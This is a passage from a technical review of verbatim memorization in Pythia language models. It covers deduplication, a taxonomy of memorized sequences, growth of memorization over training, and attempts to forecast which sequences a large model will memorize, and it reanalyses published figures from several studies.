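Other published figures give the missing rates. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, list how many sequences each deduplicated model memorized. For the standard models, the rates follow from the overlap between what each model memorized ($A$) and what the 12B model memorized ($B$). Biderman's group published the overlap as a share of $A$ and as a share of $B$, and dividing one by the other gives the relative size of the two sets:

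$$\frac{|A\cap B|\,/\,|B|}{|A\cap B|\,/\,|A|}=\frac{|A|}{|B|}$$

For the standard 70M model, this ratio is 0.197 / 0.956, or 0.206. The 12B model memorized 1.62 percent of the openings, so the 70M model memorized about 0.33 percent. The same calculation for the deduplicated models comes within about 4 percent of the listed counts.

| Model | Standard (derived, except 12B) | Deduplicated | Difference |
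|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.33% | 0.28% | −16% |
| 410M | 0.69% | 0.55% | −20% |
| 1.0B | 0.89% | 0.71% | −21% |
| 1.4B | 0.97% | 0.72% | −26% |
| 2.8B | 1.17% | 0.93% | −21% |
| 6.9B | 1.46% | 1.15% | −21% |
| 12B | 1.62% | 1.28% | −21% |

Some rows are less reliable. Prashanth and colleagues left out the 160M model because its list looked abnormal, possibly because of a bug. The deduplicated 1B and 1.4B models have oddly similar rates, and EleutherAI later added a file labelled "new" for the deduplicated 1B model to its published lists, *pythia-memorized-evals*. The 2.8B row is doubtful because EleutherAI probably trained the deduplicated 2.8B model on the standard Pile by mistake.

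### Why deduplication does not remove more

Deduplication made the Pile 38 percent smaller, but memorization fell by only about 21 percent. One reason is that EleutherAI compared whole documents, using MinHash to estimate the number of short runs of text two documents share as a fraction of all the distinct runs across both. If two source files each contain 1,000 distinct runs and share a licence notice of 200, their similarity is 200 / 1,800, or 0.11. This is far below the threshold of 0.87, so both copies of the notice stay in the data. Two documents of equal length must share about 93 percent of their runs to reach the threshold.

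Biderman and colleagues suggest that the deduplicated models' second pass through their data may also have offset some of the benefit of removing duplicates.

Their own results give this suggestion little support. They compared the two 12B models on the first 23 million sequences of each model's training data. At step 83,000, before its second pass, the deduplicated model could already reproduce 72 percent of the sequences it could reproduce at the end of training. The figure at the same step for the standard model, which never started a second pass, was 71 percent. If the second pass had added many memorized sequences, the deduplicated model's percentage would have been lower than the standard model's. The second pass therefore seems to have added few, although it covered only about half of the data.

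The comparison is also hard to interpret because each model was tested on its own training data, so removing duplicates changed the test as well as the training. Suppose a dataset has 100 sequences, ten of which are copies of one licence notice, and the model memorizes only the notice. Its memorization rate is 10 percent. With nine of the copies removed, a model that still memorizes only the notice has a rate of 1 in 91, or 1.1 percent, even though it has memorized the same text. Part of the 21 percent reduction may come from this change in the test. A better comparison would test both models on the same passages, at a checkpoint before the second pass begins. In the Pythia paper, Biderman and colleagues recommend comparing checkpoints just before and just after that point to study the effect of deduplication.

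### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

Prashanth's group named their three kinds of memorization after things people do. People recite a quotation they have heard many times, reconstruct a passage from its general pattern, and occasionally recollect something they came across once. The group sorted the sequences that the deduplicated models could reproduce as follows:

1. Count how often the 32-token continuation occurs in the data. If it occurs more than five times, the sequence is a recitation.
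2. If not, check whether the text follows a repeating or incrementing pattern. If it does, the sequence is a reconstruction.
3. Anything left over is a recollection.

The paper defines the kinds without stating which test comes first. The order above follows a diagram in a later paper on the same taxonomy and fits the published examples, in which every reconstruction has five copies or fewer. The order matters for a sequence such as the numbers from 1 to 100, which surely occurs more than five times in the Pile. It counts as a recitation here but would be a reconstruction if the pattern test came first.

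One recitation in the paper is a blog's tagline about food, cocktails and fitness, which has 52 copies. One reconstruction is the list of whole numbers from 181 to 202, which has two copies. One recollection, also with two copies, is a family law passage in numbered paragraphs, which lists the child's wishes among the points a court must weigh.

To count copies, the researchers computed a number (a hash) from the tokens in every 32-token window of the data. Identical windows have identical hashes, so the researchers could look up each continuation by its hash and then confirm that the tokens matched. This method finds copies anywhere in a training sequence, but it doesn't count windows that differ by even one token.

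The pattern test splits the text into pieces and checks whether pieces at a regular interval stay the same or change by a fixed amount. The paper gives the example "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3". The program converts the hexadecimal numbers to 241, 242 and 243, then finds two interleaved series that each increase by one.

To choose the threshold of five, Prashanth and colleagues grouped sequences by number of copies and compared the perplexities of memorized and unmemorized sequences in each group. Perplexity is $e^{\text{loss}}$, so a perplexity of 4 means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The two perplexity distributions differed most at six copies and were almost the same for highly duplicated text, so the researchers put the boundary just below six. When they used the kinds of sequence to predict memorization, thresholds of one and ten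 did not generally work better.

### Doubts about recollection

Recollection is the category that matters most for privacy, because it suggests that a model can memorize a passage after seeing it only a few times. But it includes every memorized sequence that the other two rules don't cover, and both rules are narrow. One of the published recollections is code in which function 5 returns item 5 and function 6 returns item 6. Others come from the Bible or from court opinions, which exist in many slightly different versions.

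Prashanth and colleagues also noticed the legal and religious texts. They considered whether the same wording was common in the data but split into different tokens, which an exact count would miss. They rejected this because recollection candidates with a larger number of close textual matches were no more likely to be memorized, and sometimes less likely. They suggest that the model memorizes the small differences between versions.

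Their matching test is weak evidence against a role for near-copies in general, because it matches passages by the similarity of their prompts. A near-copy with the same continuation should help the model memorize the passage, but one with a different continuation teaches it a competing answer. The two effects could cancel out, or the second could be stronger.

Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* discusses a continuation that appears once in the training data, in a list of medical abbreviations and their meanings. The model generates it correctly, but the article calls this an illusion of memorization because a model trained without the passage might generate the same text. With only one copy and no simple numerical pattern, the sequence would count as recollection under Prashanth's rules.

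In 2026, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, in *Guess or Recall?*, tested whether the three kinds differ in their attention weights, which determine how much information from each earlier token goes into processing a later one. The weights for a 64-token sequence form a grid that can be treated like an image. The researchers trained image classifiers on grids from the 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B models to tell the three kinds apart from one another and from unmemorized text.

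The classifiers correctly labeled 90 percent of the reconstructions and 77 percent of the recitations, but only 67 percent of the recollections. They mislabeled 18 percent of the recollections as reconstructions and 9 percent as recitations. One recollection was a list of file paths from the build files of Kubernetes, a program for managing servers. Its attention weights resembled those of a reconstructed series of drawing commands.

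Dentan and colleagues propose two kinds instead. They call a sequence a guess if it follows one of Prashanth's patterns or if its continuation overlaps by at least half with its prompt, and a recall otherwise. With this scheme, the classifiers recognized 91 percent of the guesses and 89 percent of the recalls. Classification is easier with fewer categories, but the scheme still performed clearly better after they adjusted for that.

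They conclude that memorization from a few exposures may be illusory. Their results show that many recollections are completed patterns, but don't rule out memorization from a few copies, because a rare passage and a common one could produce the same attention pattern once the model has memorized them. The study also leaves out the feed-forward layers, the other main part of a transformer. The near-copies that Liu's team found and Huang's injection experiments are better evidence against memorization from a few copies.

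### How each kind grows during training

Prashanth and colleagues counted the three kinds of memorized sequence in the deduplicated 12B model at seven evenly spaced checkpoints. They report that the total grows more slowly than linearly, and that recitation's share of it falls while recollection's rises. They also report that reconstruction suddenly increases about 86 percent of the way through training, and suggest that the model may learn to complete more complex templates at that point.

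The counts in their appendix contradict much of this. The last column of the table below shows the total divided by the number of sequences the model had trained on.

| Training completed | Recitation | Reconstruction | Recollection | Total | Share of sequences seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 137,681 | 7,960 | 17,777 | 163,418 | 0.69% |
| 30% | 301,146 | 15,379 | 42,338 | 358,863 | 0.82% |
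| 44% | 489,629 | 23,333 | 72,105 | 585,067 | 0.91% |
| 58% | 710,823 | 31,260 | 109,985 | 852,068 | 1.00% |
| 72% | 999,867 | 38,999 | 156,712 | 1,195,578 | 1.13% |
| 86% | 1,308,538 | 47,145 | 208,372 | 1,564,055 | 1.24% |
| 100% | 1,566,369 | 55,114 | 249,733 | 1,871,216 | 1.28% |

The total number of memorized sequences grows faster than linearly with training. From the first row to the last, training increases about sixfold and the total more than elevenfold. Growth slows only in the last interval.

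The paper reports that reconstruction rises from 3.01 percent of memorized sequences at the 86 percent checkpoint to 4.10 percent at the end of training. That jump doesn't match the counts, since 55,114 reconstructions out of 1,871,216 memorized sequences is 2.9 percent. The counts are more believable. Reconstructions rise by between 7,400 and 8,200 in every interval, and the 12B model's final count is close to the 6.9B model's 53,968. A share of 4.10 percent would mean about 76,700 reconstructions, with nearly 30,000 of them added in the last interval.

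Recitation's share fell from 84.3 percent to 83.4 percent at the 58 percent checkpoint, then rose slightly to 83.7 percent. Recollection's share rose throughout, from 10.9 to 13.3 percent.

The differences between model sizes are larger. The 12B model has 1.8 times as many reconstructions as the 70M model, 4.3 times as many recitations and 13.5 times as many recollections. Small models can already complete most of the simple patterns, but memorizing the rarer text takes a larger model.

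### What explains the growth

Prashanth and colleagues use these trends to argue that neither of two simple explanations is sufficient to account for the increase in memorization during training. One is steady accumulation, in which the model memorizes a fixed proportion of the text it trains on. The other is that the model trains repeatedly on the same highly duplicated passages until it can reproduce them. They conclude that both contribute, along with other factors they have not identified.

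Testing the first explanation requires knowing which sequences the counts cover. They seem to cover only those the model had trained on by each checkpoint. If the final model's 1.87 million memorized sequences are spread evenly through the data, about 301,000 of them are among the first 23.6 million sequences, which the model had seen by the 16 percent checkpoint. Based on Biderman's comparison of that checkpoint with the finished model, the earlier one should have been able to reproduce about 171,000 sequences in this part of the data, which is close to the table's count of 163,418.

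If memorized sequences accumulated steadily, the last column of the table would stay at 0.69 percent and the final total would be about 1.02 million. The actual total is 1.87 million. Prashanth's group are therefore right to reject this explanation, but the reason is that growth is faster than steady accumulation would produce, not slower.

The additional growth comes largely from sequences the model had already trained on. Biderman's figures imply that the finished model could reproduce about 287,000 of the first 23.6 million sequences, up from 163,418 at the 16 percent checkpoint. The final count is 1.2 percent of those sequences, close to the 1.28 percent for the training data as a whole. The model therefore became able to reproduce many sequences long after it had trained on them, possibly by seeing other copies, by getting better at predicting text in general, or both.

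Steady accumulation describes reconstruction quite well. Reconstructions make up 0.034 percent of the sequences seen at the first checkpoint and 0.038 percent at the last. The simplest interpretation is that the model had learned these patterns before the first checkpoint and the count rises because the data contains more patterned sequences to complete.

The case against the second explanation, that repeated exposure caused all the growth, is weaker. Prashanth and colleagues argue that if this were true, recitation would be the main source of new memorized sequences, and they take its falling share as evidence that it isn't. But recitations account for about 1.43 million of the 1.71 million sequences added between the first and last checkpoints, or 84 percent, so recitation supplied most of the growth even though its share of the total fell slightly.

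Recollections account for another 14 percent, and repetition may also play a role there. Some have near-copies that the exact count missed, and the second pass through the data, which began about two thirds of the way through training, repeated rare passages. The counts are therefore consistent with repeated exposure causing most of the growth, but they don't prove it.

The published training order would allow a direct test of whether repetition drives the growth in extractable sequences. For every sequence that becomes extractable between two checkpoints, researchers could count the exact and near-copies in the batches between them, then do the same for similar sequences that remain unextractable. If repetition drives the growth, the newly extractable sequences should have more copies in that interval than the others.

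### Properties of memorized text

Prashanth and colleagues also examined which properties of a text make the model more likely to memorize it. They fitted a separate logistic regression for each kind of sequence, using all sequences of that kind, whether or not the model memorized them. Each regression predicts the probability of memorization from a weighted sum of the sequence's properties, so the weights indicate how much each property matters.

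More copies made recollection candidates more likely to be memorized but hardly affected recitation candidates. The researchers infer that exposure beyond five copies adds little. The weak effect may instead result from how they scaled the data. They divided each property by its overall spread, and copy counts in their examples reach almost 19,000. On that scale, 6 copies and 60 copies are nearly the same, and a linear weight can't capture a difference that matters only at low counts. Taking logarithms would have solved this problem, but they don't mention doing so.

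Sequences of all three kinds were more likely to be memorized if their continuations were predictable. This is partly true by definition, because the model can reproduce a sequence only if it ranks every true token first, and such tokens tend to have high probabilities. The result for prompts is more informative. Recitation and recollection candidates were more likely to be memorized if their prompts were hard to predict, but reconstruction candidates were not. Prashanth and colleagues suggest that an unusual prompt identifies one particular continuation. For example, a docket number followed by two surnames probably has only one continuation in the data, whereas "The court held that" has many. Such a cue is unnecessary for patterned text because the prompt already shows the pattern.

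Recollection candidates with rare tokens were less likely to be memorized. The researchers present this as confirming work on machine translation by Verna Dankers and colleagues, who found that rare tokens are associated with more counterfactual memorization. The two results are opposite, probably because the studies measured different things. Rare tokens make a text harder to extract, but they also leave more room for the improvement that counterfactual memorization measures.

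The researchers measured compressibility by the length of the text in Huffman coding, which gives short codes to common symbols and long codes to rare ones. A program that searched for the best way to divide the sequences into three groups chose this length as the first criterion and the number of copies as the second. So compressibility carries some information about memorization. But Huffman coding depends only on how often each symbol occurs, so a repeating phrase has the same length as a random shuffle of its symbols. A method that takes order into account, such as the standard compression program Duan's group used, would detect repetition better.

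Code was more likely to be memorized than ordinary prose in all three categories, at every model size and checkpoint. Its strict syntax leaves fewer possible continuations, and programmers copy a lot of it between projects.

### Patterns learned over repeated passes

Text in Pythia's training data varies in both how often it appears and how regular it is, so it is hard to tell which determines when the model memorizes it. In Panwar and colleagues' repeated-pass experiments, the models saw each sequence once per pass, so extra passes do not explain why some sequences were memorized earlier than others.

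When Panwar and colleagues mixed several datasets, the models memorized each in a distinct burst, and the bursts came in a consistent order. The researchers think each dataset has its own patterns and the models learn some patterns before others. Learning the easier patterns also helped the models with unseen text, but learning the more complex ones did not. In datasets with weak patterns or none, larger models sometimes memorized later than smaller ones, a delay the researchers call overthinking.

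Even Pythia's deduplicated models made only about one and a half passes through their data, so a rare passage had one or two chances to be memorized, rather than the repeated chances that multi-epoch training gives. The closest equivalent to repeated epochs in Pythia is text with many copies, such as licence notices, which the models see throughout training. Panwar's results are therefore more relevant to recitation than to recollection.

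They also suggest where to look for a burst in Pythia. If simple patterns come first, reconstruction should have risen sharply before the 16 percent checkpoint, the earliest that Prashanth's group tested. Pythia has 33 checkpoints before that one, including the random weights at step 0. Researchers could run a fixed set of patterned sequences through all of them and compare the results with those for heavily copied prose. Doing this at several model sizes would also show whether larger models are slower to memorize irregular text. The existing counts by size can't show that because they cover only the finished models.

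## Predicting final memorization from early checkpoints

By the end of training, the deduplicated 12B model could reproduce many sequences that it had trained on long before and could not reproduce at first. A developer who wants to know which passages a finished model will recite must therefore either predict them or complete the training run. Biderman and colleagues tried to predict them with less compute by testing either an early checkpoint of the same model or a smaller model. Both methods missed many of the sequences that the full model went on to memorize. Later predictors do well on samples with equal numbers of memorized and unmemorized sequences, but the 12B model memorizes fewer than 2% of the sequences in Pythia's training data.

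### The engineer's problem

Biderman's group imagine an engineer who is about to train a model with billions of parameters. A small part of the training data, such as personal information, is text that the model should not memorize. The engineer can afford a good deal of testing beforehand, provided that it costs much less than the full run. The group estimate the cost of a run as

$$C = 6 \times N \times T$$

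where $N$ is the number of parameters, $T$ is the number of training tokens and $C$ counts arithmetic operations. For 12 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, that is about $2.2 \times 10^{22}$ operations. Training a model half the size costs half as much, and so does stopping the full-size model halfway.

The forecast itself is simple. The engineer runs the 32-token test on the cheap model and predicts that the full model will memorize exactly the sequences that pass. If $F$ is the set of sequences flagged in this way and $M$ is the set that the finished model memorizes, then

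$$\text{precision}=\frac{|F\cap M|}{|F|}\qquad\text{recall}=\frac{|F\cap M|}{|M|}$$

Precision is the share of flagged sequences that the full model memorizes, and recall is the share of memorized sequences that the engineer flagged.

A miss is much worse than a false alarm, because the engineer completes the full training run and ends up with a model that may leak the passage. After a false alarm, the engineer only discards a model that has used little compute and could have been trained further. Biderman and colleagues therefore care mainly about recall and would accept low precision to get it.

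### What an early checkpoint misses

Between step 23,000 (16 percent of training) and step 123,000 (86 percent), the 12B model's precision rose from 0.918 to 0.943 and its recall rose from 0.500 to 0.916.

Suppose the finished model memorizes 1,000 of the tested sequences. An engineer who predicts these from the checkpoint at step 23,000 finds the 500 that the model can reproduce at that point and misses the other 500. The predictions have a precision of 0.918, so the engineer flags $500/0.918 \approx 545$ sequences in total, including about 45 that the finished model cannot reproduce. Waiting until step 123,000 reduces the misses to 84, but most of the training budget has been spent by then.

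At the 12B model's overall memorization rate of 1.62 percent, 1,000 memorized sequences would come from a pool of about 61,700. If the model cannot reproduce a randomly picked sequence from that pool at step 23,000, the chance that the sequence is among the 1,000 falls from 1.62 percent to about 500 in 61,200, or 0.82 percent, which only halves the risk. If the model can reproduce the sequence, the chance rises to 92 percent. The engineer needs to rule out memorization, which the early test does poorly, although it is good at confirming that the model will memorize a sequence.

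These figures depend on which sequences the comparison covers. By step 23,000 the model had trained on only 16 percent of the 146 million sequences, so if the comparison covered all of them, recall could not rise much above 0.16 unless the model could complete text it had not trained on. Biderman and colleagues state that the plots accompanying the table cover only the first 23 million sequences, because the model had trained on no others by their earliest checkpoint. The recall of 0.500 suggests that the table has the same limit. If so, the 500 misses are sequences that the model had already trained on but learned to reproduce only later.

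Precision barely changes over most of the run, staying between 0.911 and 0.918 at the five checkpoints from step 23,000 to step 103,000. Whichever of these checkpoints the engineer uses, about 8 or 9 percent of the flagged sequences are not memorized at the end of training. This looks more like sequences moving back and forth across the memorization threshold than a steady loss of memory. If the model were gradually forgetting, precision should be lowest at the earliest checkpoint, which has the most training left.

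Recall also has a ceiling, because

$$\text{recall}=\text{precision}\times\frac{|F|}{|M|}$$

At step 23,000 the model can reproduce about 54 percent as many of these sequences as at the end of training, so recall could not exceed 54 percent even if every flag were correct. To catch more, the engineer has to flag more sequences, for example by treating any memorization score above 0.5 as a warning. Biderman and colleagues used only perfect matches as warnings, although the engineer they describe would accept lower precision in exchange for higher recall.

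### The correction

An earlier draft of the paper reached the opposite conclusion. It gave a recall of 0.918 and a precision of 0.500 at step 23,000, and claimed that analysts could rely on an early checkpoint to identify sequences the finished model would not memorize. The corrected version explains that an error in the analysis code had produced a substantially higher recall. Both versions give the same figures for the 12B checkpoints, but with the two columns swapped.

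The precision of 0.500 in the draft's table conflicts with other results in the draft. It would mean that by the end of training, the model could no longer reproduce half of the sequences it could reproduce at step 23,000. But the draft also reported that the model failed to reproduce only about 10 percent of those sequences at the next checkpoint tested, and that the share it could reproduce then rose over the rest of the run. Those results fit a precision above 0.9.

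The corrected paper repeats the analysis on the deduplicated 12B model and finds the same pattern. Recall rises from 0.523 at step 23,000 to 0.920 at step 123,000, while precision stays between 0.915 and 0.949.

### Checkpoints and smaller models at equal cost

Smaller models offer another way to forecast the 12B model's memorization. Biderman and colleagues compared the sequences each finished model memorized with those the 12B model memorized. The table below combines these results with those for the 12B checkpoints. The cost column applies the cost formula to the sizes in the models' names.

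| Model tested | Share of full cost | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M, finished | 0.6% | 0.956 | 0.197 |
| 160M, finished | 1.3% | 0.948 | 0.289 |
| 410M, finished | 3.4% | 0.940 | 0.401 |
| 1.0B, finished | 8% | 0.931 | 0.512 |
| 1.4B, finished | 12% | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| 12B, step 23,000 | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| 2.8B, finished | 23% | 0.909 | 0.658 |
| 12B, step 43,000 | 30% | 0.915 | 0.575 |
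| 12B, step 63,000 | 44% | 0.913 | 0.641 |
| 6.9B, finished | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 |
| 12B, step 83,000 | 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 |
| 12B, step 103,000 | 72% | 0.916 | 0.809 |
| 12B, step 123,000 | 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 |

For the same money, a fully trained smaller model has better recall than a partly trained 12B model. The 6.9B model costs about the same as the 12B model at step 83,000, but of 1,000 memorized sequences, the engineer would miss 205 with the 6.9B model and 289 with the 12B checkpoint. The smaller model has also trained on the whole dataset, so the engineer can test any passage without first moving it to the start of the training order.

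Biderman and colleagues extend the comparison to partly trained smaller models. With very little compute, a larger model stopped early predicts better than a smaller one trained for longer. From about 1 percent of the full run's compute, models of different sizes predict equally well for the same compute. From about 10 percent, the smallest model that can use all of that compute predicts best. The researchers therefore recommend training the smallest model possible, on no more tokens than the final run will use. They still consider none of the low-compute options accurate enough. At 12 percent of the full run's compute, the predictions would miss 446 of every 1,000 memorized sequences.

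Precision and recall did not form straight lines when plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, unlike the quantities studied in most scaling research. The precision of the 12B checkpoints also looked quite different from that of the smaller models. One likely reason is that the 12B checkpoints are earlier versions of the model they are supposed to predict, so both measures must reach 1 at step 143,000. The smaller models need not reach 1, and their precision falls as model size increases, probably because larger models memorize more sequences that only just pass the test.

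*Position*, the 2026 paper by Biderman, Khan and colleagues, still credits the 2023 study with showing that intermediate checkpoints predict final memorization better than smaller finished models. The corrected figures support this only for late checkpoints. The finished 1.0B model predicts what the final 12B model memorizes with slightly higher recall than the 12B checkpoint at step 23,000, and it took half as much compute to train.

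### Emergent memorization

Researchers call an ability emergent when large models have it to a degree that nobody could have extrapolated from smaller ones. Often the smaller models score near zero and performance rises sharply at some size. Biderman and colleagues call memorization emergent when a large model memorizes data and nobody could have predicted this from the behavior of smaller models. They report evidence of "emergent" or "semi-emergent" behavior, acknowledge that the analogy to emergent abilities is imperfect, and recommend studying models larger than 12B parameters.

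Overall recall rises steadily with model size, by roughly 0.08 to 0.1 with each doubling from the 70M model to the 6.9B model. The 70M model's recall is low mostly because it memorizes so little. Its list of memorized sequences is about a fifth as long as the 12B model's, so its recall could be at most 0.206, and it is 0.197. The 12B model memorizes almost everything that a small model does, but it is hard to predict which other sequences it will memorize.

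The strict test can make a sequence's gradual improvement across model sizes look abrupt, because the sequence counts as newly memorized at 12B even if the 6.9B model missed only one token. In *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2024) used graded memorization scores to sort sequences from the deduplicated Pythia models into five bands. They then checked how many sequences changed band between the 410M and 2.8B models, and between the 2.8B and 12B models. Most stayed in the same band, including over 90 percent of the highly memorized ones. A few dropped from a high band to a low one, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that some memorization is random.

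To judge how much memorization is emergent, one could take the sequences that only the 12B model memorizes and check their scores in the 2.8B model. If most of them already scored high, graded scores from small models could predict much of what the strict test misses. If they scored no higher than other text the 2.8B model had not memorized, the term "emergent" would be justified.

### Predicting from the text

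Biderman's group ignored the content of the sequences and suggested that later work look for text properties that predict memorization. Prashanth and colleagues did this with their separate logistic regressions for recitation, reconstruction and recollection candidates.

They compared this predictor with a single regression for all sequences and with three regressions based on groups that their search program had chosen. Prashanth's division gave better calibrated predictions, meaning that the predicted probabilities were closer to the actual frequencies. It was also more accurate, except on recollection candidates, where its precision was low. The automatic division did worse even though the researchers chose it for its score on the test data, which gave it an advantage. However, the program considered only cut-offs at the quartiles of each property, so it may never have tried the boundary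 of five copies.

The low precision on recollection candidates is a serious weakness for anyone concerned with privacy, but it is hard to avoid. The finished 12B model has 249,733 recollections among 146 million sequences. Even if only half of all sequences were recollection candidates, the model would have memorized about one in 290 of them. A predictor that wrongly flagged just 1 percent of the rest would produce almost three false alarms for every recollection. The researchers also gave memorized and unmemorized sequences equal total weight in training, which makes a predictor flag sequences as memorized more readily than the true frequency of memorization justifies.

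One input to the regressions, perplexity, comes from the trained model, so an engineer couldn't use them as they stand to forecast memorization. According to Eichin and colleagues, Prashanth's group used the final checkpoint. An engineer could use perplexity from an early checkpoint instead. The other inputs, such as the number of copies and token frequencies, depend only on the dataset, so the engineer could compute them before training starts.

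### Predicting token by token

Chen and colleagues trained a separate transformer to predict whether each token in a Pythia model's continuation would match the training text. They gave it the Pythia model's last-layer vectors at each step, along with statistics such as entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

For 32-token continuations from the 12B model, the predictor was right at 80.8 percent of positions, but it was right at all 32 positions for only 6.4 percent of sequences. If its errors were independent, the second figure would be about 0.1 percent ($0.808^{32}$), so the errors must cluster in particular sequences. Results were slightly worse for smaller models, with 78.6 and 5.9 percent for the 70M model.

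Accuracy at single positions can be misleading. If 80 percent of the tokens in a test set do not match the training text, a program that always answers "no match" will be right 80 percent of the time without detecting any memorization. Chen's table has no such baseline. The sequences that the transformer got entirely right mostly had low memorization scores, and for the 6.9B model none had a high score. The transformer therefore did worst on high-scoring sequences, which are the ones the engineer most needs to find.

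The researchers explain this by how entropy changes at the boundary between prompt and continuation. In an analysis of 10,000 sentences, entropy rose sharply when a model began to generate unmemorized text and fell when it began to generate memorized text. The fall was smaller than the rise, and even smaller in larger models, so memorized text gives a weaker signal.

Like Prashanth's regressions, this method describes a model that already exists. Obtaining the last-layer vectors requires running the model, and anyone who has both the model and the training text can check for memorization by comparing the model's output with the text. The method could still help someone who has the model but not the training data. Chen and colleagues present the experiment as analysis and say that performance was not its main aim.

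### Loss and gradients at step 10,000

Eichin and colleagues predicted memorization from early checkpoints. They used 128 sequences, half of which the finished model could reproduce. Their linear classifier added up weighted features and predicted memorization if the sum exceeded 0.5. One feature was the loss on the sequence. Five others came from the gradients of a simulated training update, such as whether an update on other text would help or harm the model's prediction of the sequence. All the features came from a single checkpoint.

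To test the classifier, they divided the sequences into six groups and tested it on each group after training it on the other five. For the 1B model at step 10,000 (7 percent of training), the classifier was right 90.6 percent of the time with all the features, 84.4 percent with loss alone, and 75.0 percent with the gradient features alone. The best result was 96.1 percent, at step 40,000.

The gradient features helped more in larger models. For the 6.9B model at step 10,000, accuracy was 88.3 percent with all the features and 77.3 percent with loss alone. Eichin and colleagues suggest that loss becomes less informative as models grow because larger models also predict the unmemorized sequences well.

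These gaps come from a small number of the 128 sequences. The gradient features added 8 correct answers for the 1B model (116 instead of 108) and 14 for the 6.9B model (113 instead of 99). The 6.9B gain is less likely to be due to chance, and for that model, loss alone matched the gradient features only at the last checkpoint.

Some of the accuracy comes from the kind of text in each group. Up to step 256, the classifier was right 67 to 69 percent of the time. The model could have seen few of the rarer sequences by then, so common wording is probably the cause, as with the early separation in loss. An engineer can still use the prediction whatever the source of the signal, but its accuracy may depend on how the researchers chose the unmemorized sequences.

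The gradient features also take a lot of compute. Eichin and colleagues say computing them for the whole training set is infeasible, and they describe the classifier as a proof of concept that does not compete directly with the work of Biderman's and Prashanth's groups. Loss takes much less compute because it requires only running the model on each sequence.

### Accuracy when memorized text is rare

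An accuracy of 90.6 percent at step 10,000 seems far better than a recall of 0.500 at step 23,000, but the two numbers measure different things. In Eichin's sample, half of the sequences are memorized. In the Pile, the share is between 1 and 2 percent. If $\pi$ is the share of memorized sequences, $r$ is recall and $f$ is the share of unmemorized sequences that the classifier wrongly flags, then

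$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

Suppose the model memorizes 1 percent of 10,000 sequences and the classifier mislabels 9.4 percent of both the memorized and the unmemorized sequences.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized | 91 | 9 | 100 |
| Not memorized | 931 | 8,969 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,022 | 8,978 | 10,000 |

Only 91 of the 1,022 flagged sequences, or about 9 percent, would be memorized. In a balanced sample with the same error rates, 90.6 percent of flagged sequences would be memorized.

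The classifier's real precision on the Pile could be higher or lower than the 9 percent in this example. Half of Eichin's unmemorized sequences occur more than five times in the data, much more often than ordinary text, and such sequences may be unusually hard to tell apart from memorized ones. If so, real precision would be higher. But Eichin's group also filtered out code, repetitive passages and text with many digits, and the classifier might do worse on those. The paper's overall accuracy also doesn't show whether the two error rates are equal.

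The engineer might still prefer this classifier because it may well be more sensitive. In the illustration, it misses 9 of 100 memorized sequences, while Biderman's strict test misses 50 at step 23,000. With the same recall on a balanced sample, the strict test would be right only about 75 percent of the time, because it would miss half of the memorized sequences and flag almost none of the others. But the classifier raises more false alarms. It wrongly flags 9.4 percent of unmemorized sequences in this example, compared with about 0.07 percent for the strict test. An engineer who stopped the run at every warning from the classifier would almost never finish training, even with only a hundred sensitive passages to check. Deleting the flagged passages would be more practical, if losing about a tenth of the sensitive text is acceptable.

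Eichin's sample of 128 sequences is too small to show whether at least half of the sequences the classifier flags would be memorized. For that, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about 0.9 percent of unmemorized text. The sample has only 64 unmemorized sequences, so even if the classifier had made no mistakes on them, its true false-positive rate could still be almost 5 percent, by the usual 95 percent upper limit of about $3/n$. At that rate, precision would be below 20 percent even with perfect recall.

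A decisive test would compare methods on a large random sample of the training data, with each method using the same amount of compute and flagging the same number of sequences. Loss at an early checkpoint would be a natural first predictor. Researchers could add the number of copies of each sequence that the model has yet to train on, which they can count because Pythia's data order is public. Eichin and colleagues left out the number of copies because they had balanced their groups by it.

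### The open problem

*Position* lists forecasting among the basic gaps in memorization research. The problem is to predict which specific sequences a large model will memorize from a dataset in a fixed order, without training that model in full. The paper describes the methods of 2023 as insufficient and the core question as still open, despite the later work it cites, including that of Prashanth's group.

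Biderman, Khan and colleagues contrast this with predicting loss. Laboratories can forecast a model's final loss with reasonable accuracy from its size and compute budget, and they use these forecasts to plan training runs and notice when one is going wrong. But overall loss is an average over many tokens, so it can be predictable even when the outcome for each sequence is not.

The paper calls for a theory that predicts memorization rates from spare capacity, knowledge of the language and competing data together. Such a theory could guide the placement of sensitive data. It could also help determine whether a small model can safely train on data that a larger one would memorize, which the paper also leaves open.

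## Where memorized sequences are written in the network

Eichin and colleagues found that Pythia models learn memorized sequences mainly in their lower layers. They divided the effect of a training update among its causes and among the model's weights. This shows which weights change as the model learns a sequence, whereas the loss at an early checkpoint only helps predict whether the model will memorize it. They also found that setting a tiny fraction of the weights to zero stops a fully trained model from reciting memorized sequences. Recitation therefore depends on those weights, but the sequences may be stored elsewhere, because reciting a passage also requires the model to read the prompt and retrieve what it has stored.

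### Layers, heads, MLP blocks and gradients

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that it looks up in a table of input embeddings. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (16 in Pythia-1B). Each layer adds to the vector at every position, and the model computes its next-token probabilities from the final vectors. The lower layers are those nearest the input. Researchers number layers and heads from zero, so layer 0 is the first layer.

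Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. At each position, a head compares the current vector with the vectors of the tokens so far, gives each token a share of its attention, and adds information from them in those proportions. The weights in the query and key projections determine the shares, and those in the value projection determine what the head passes on.

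The second part is the MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron), which processes each position separately. It computes several thousand numbers, called neurons, and uses each one to scale a fixed vector. Its output is

$$o=\sum_i h_i v_i$$

where $h_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $v_i$ is that neuron's vector. Many researchers regard MLP blocks as the model's memory for facts, because an active neuron can make particular next tokens more likely.

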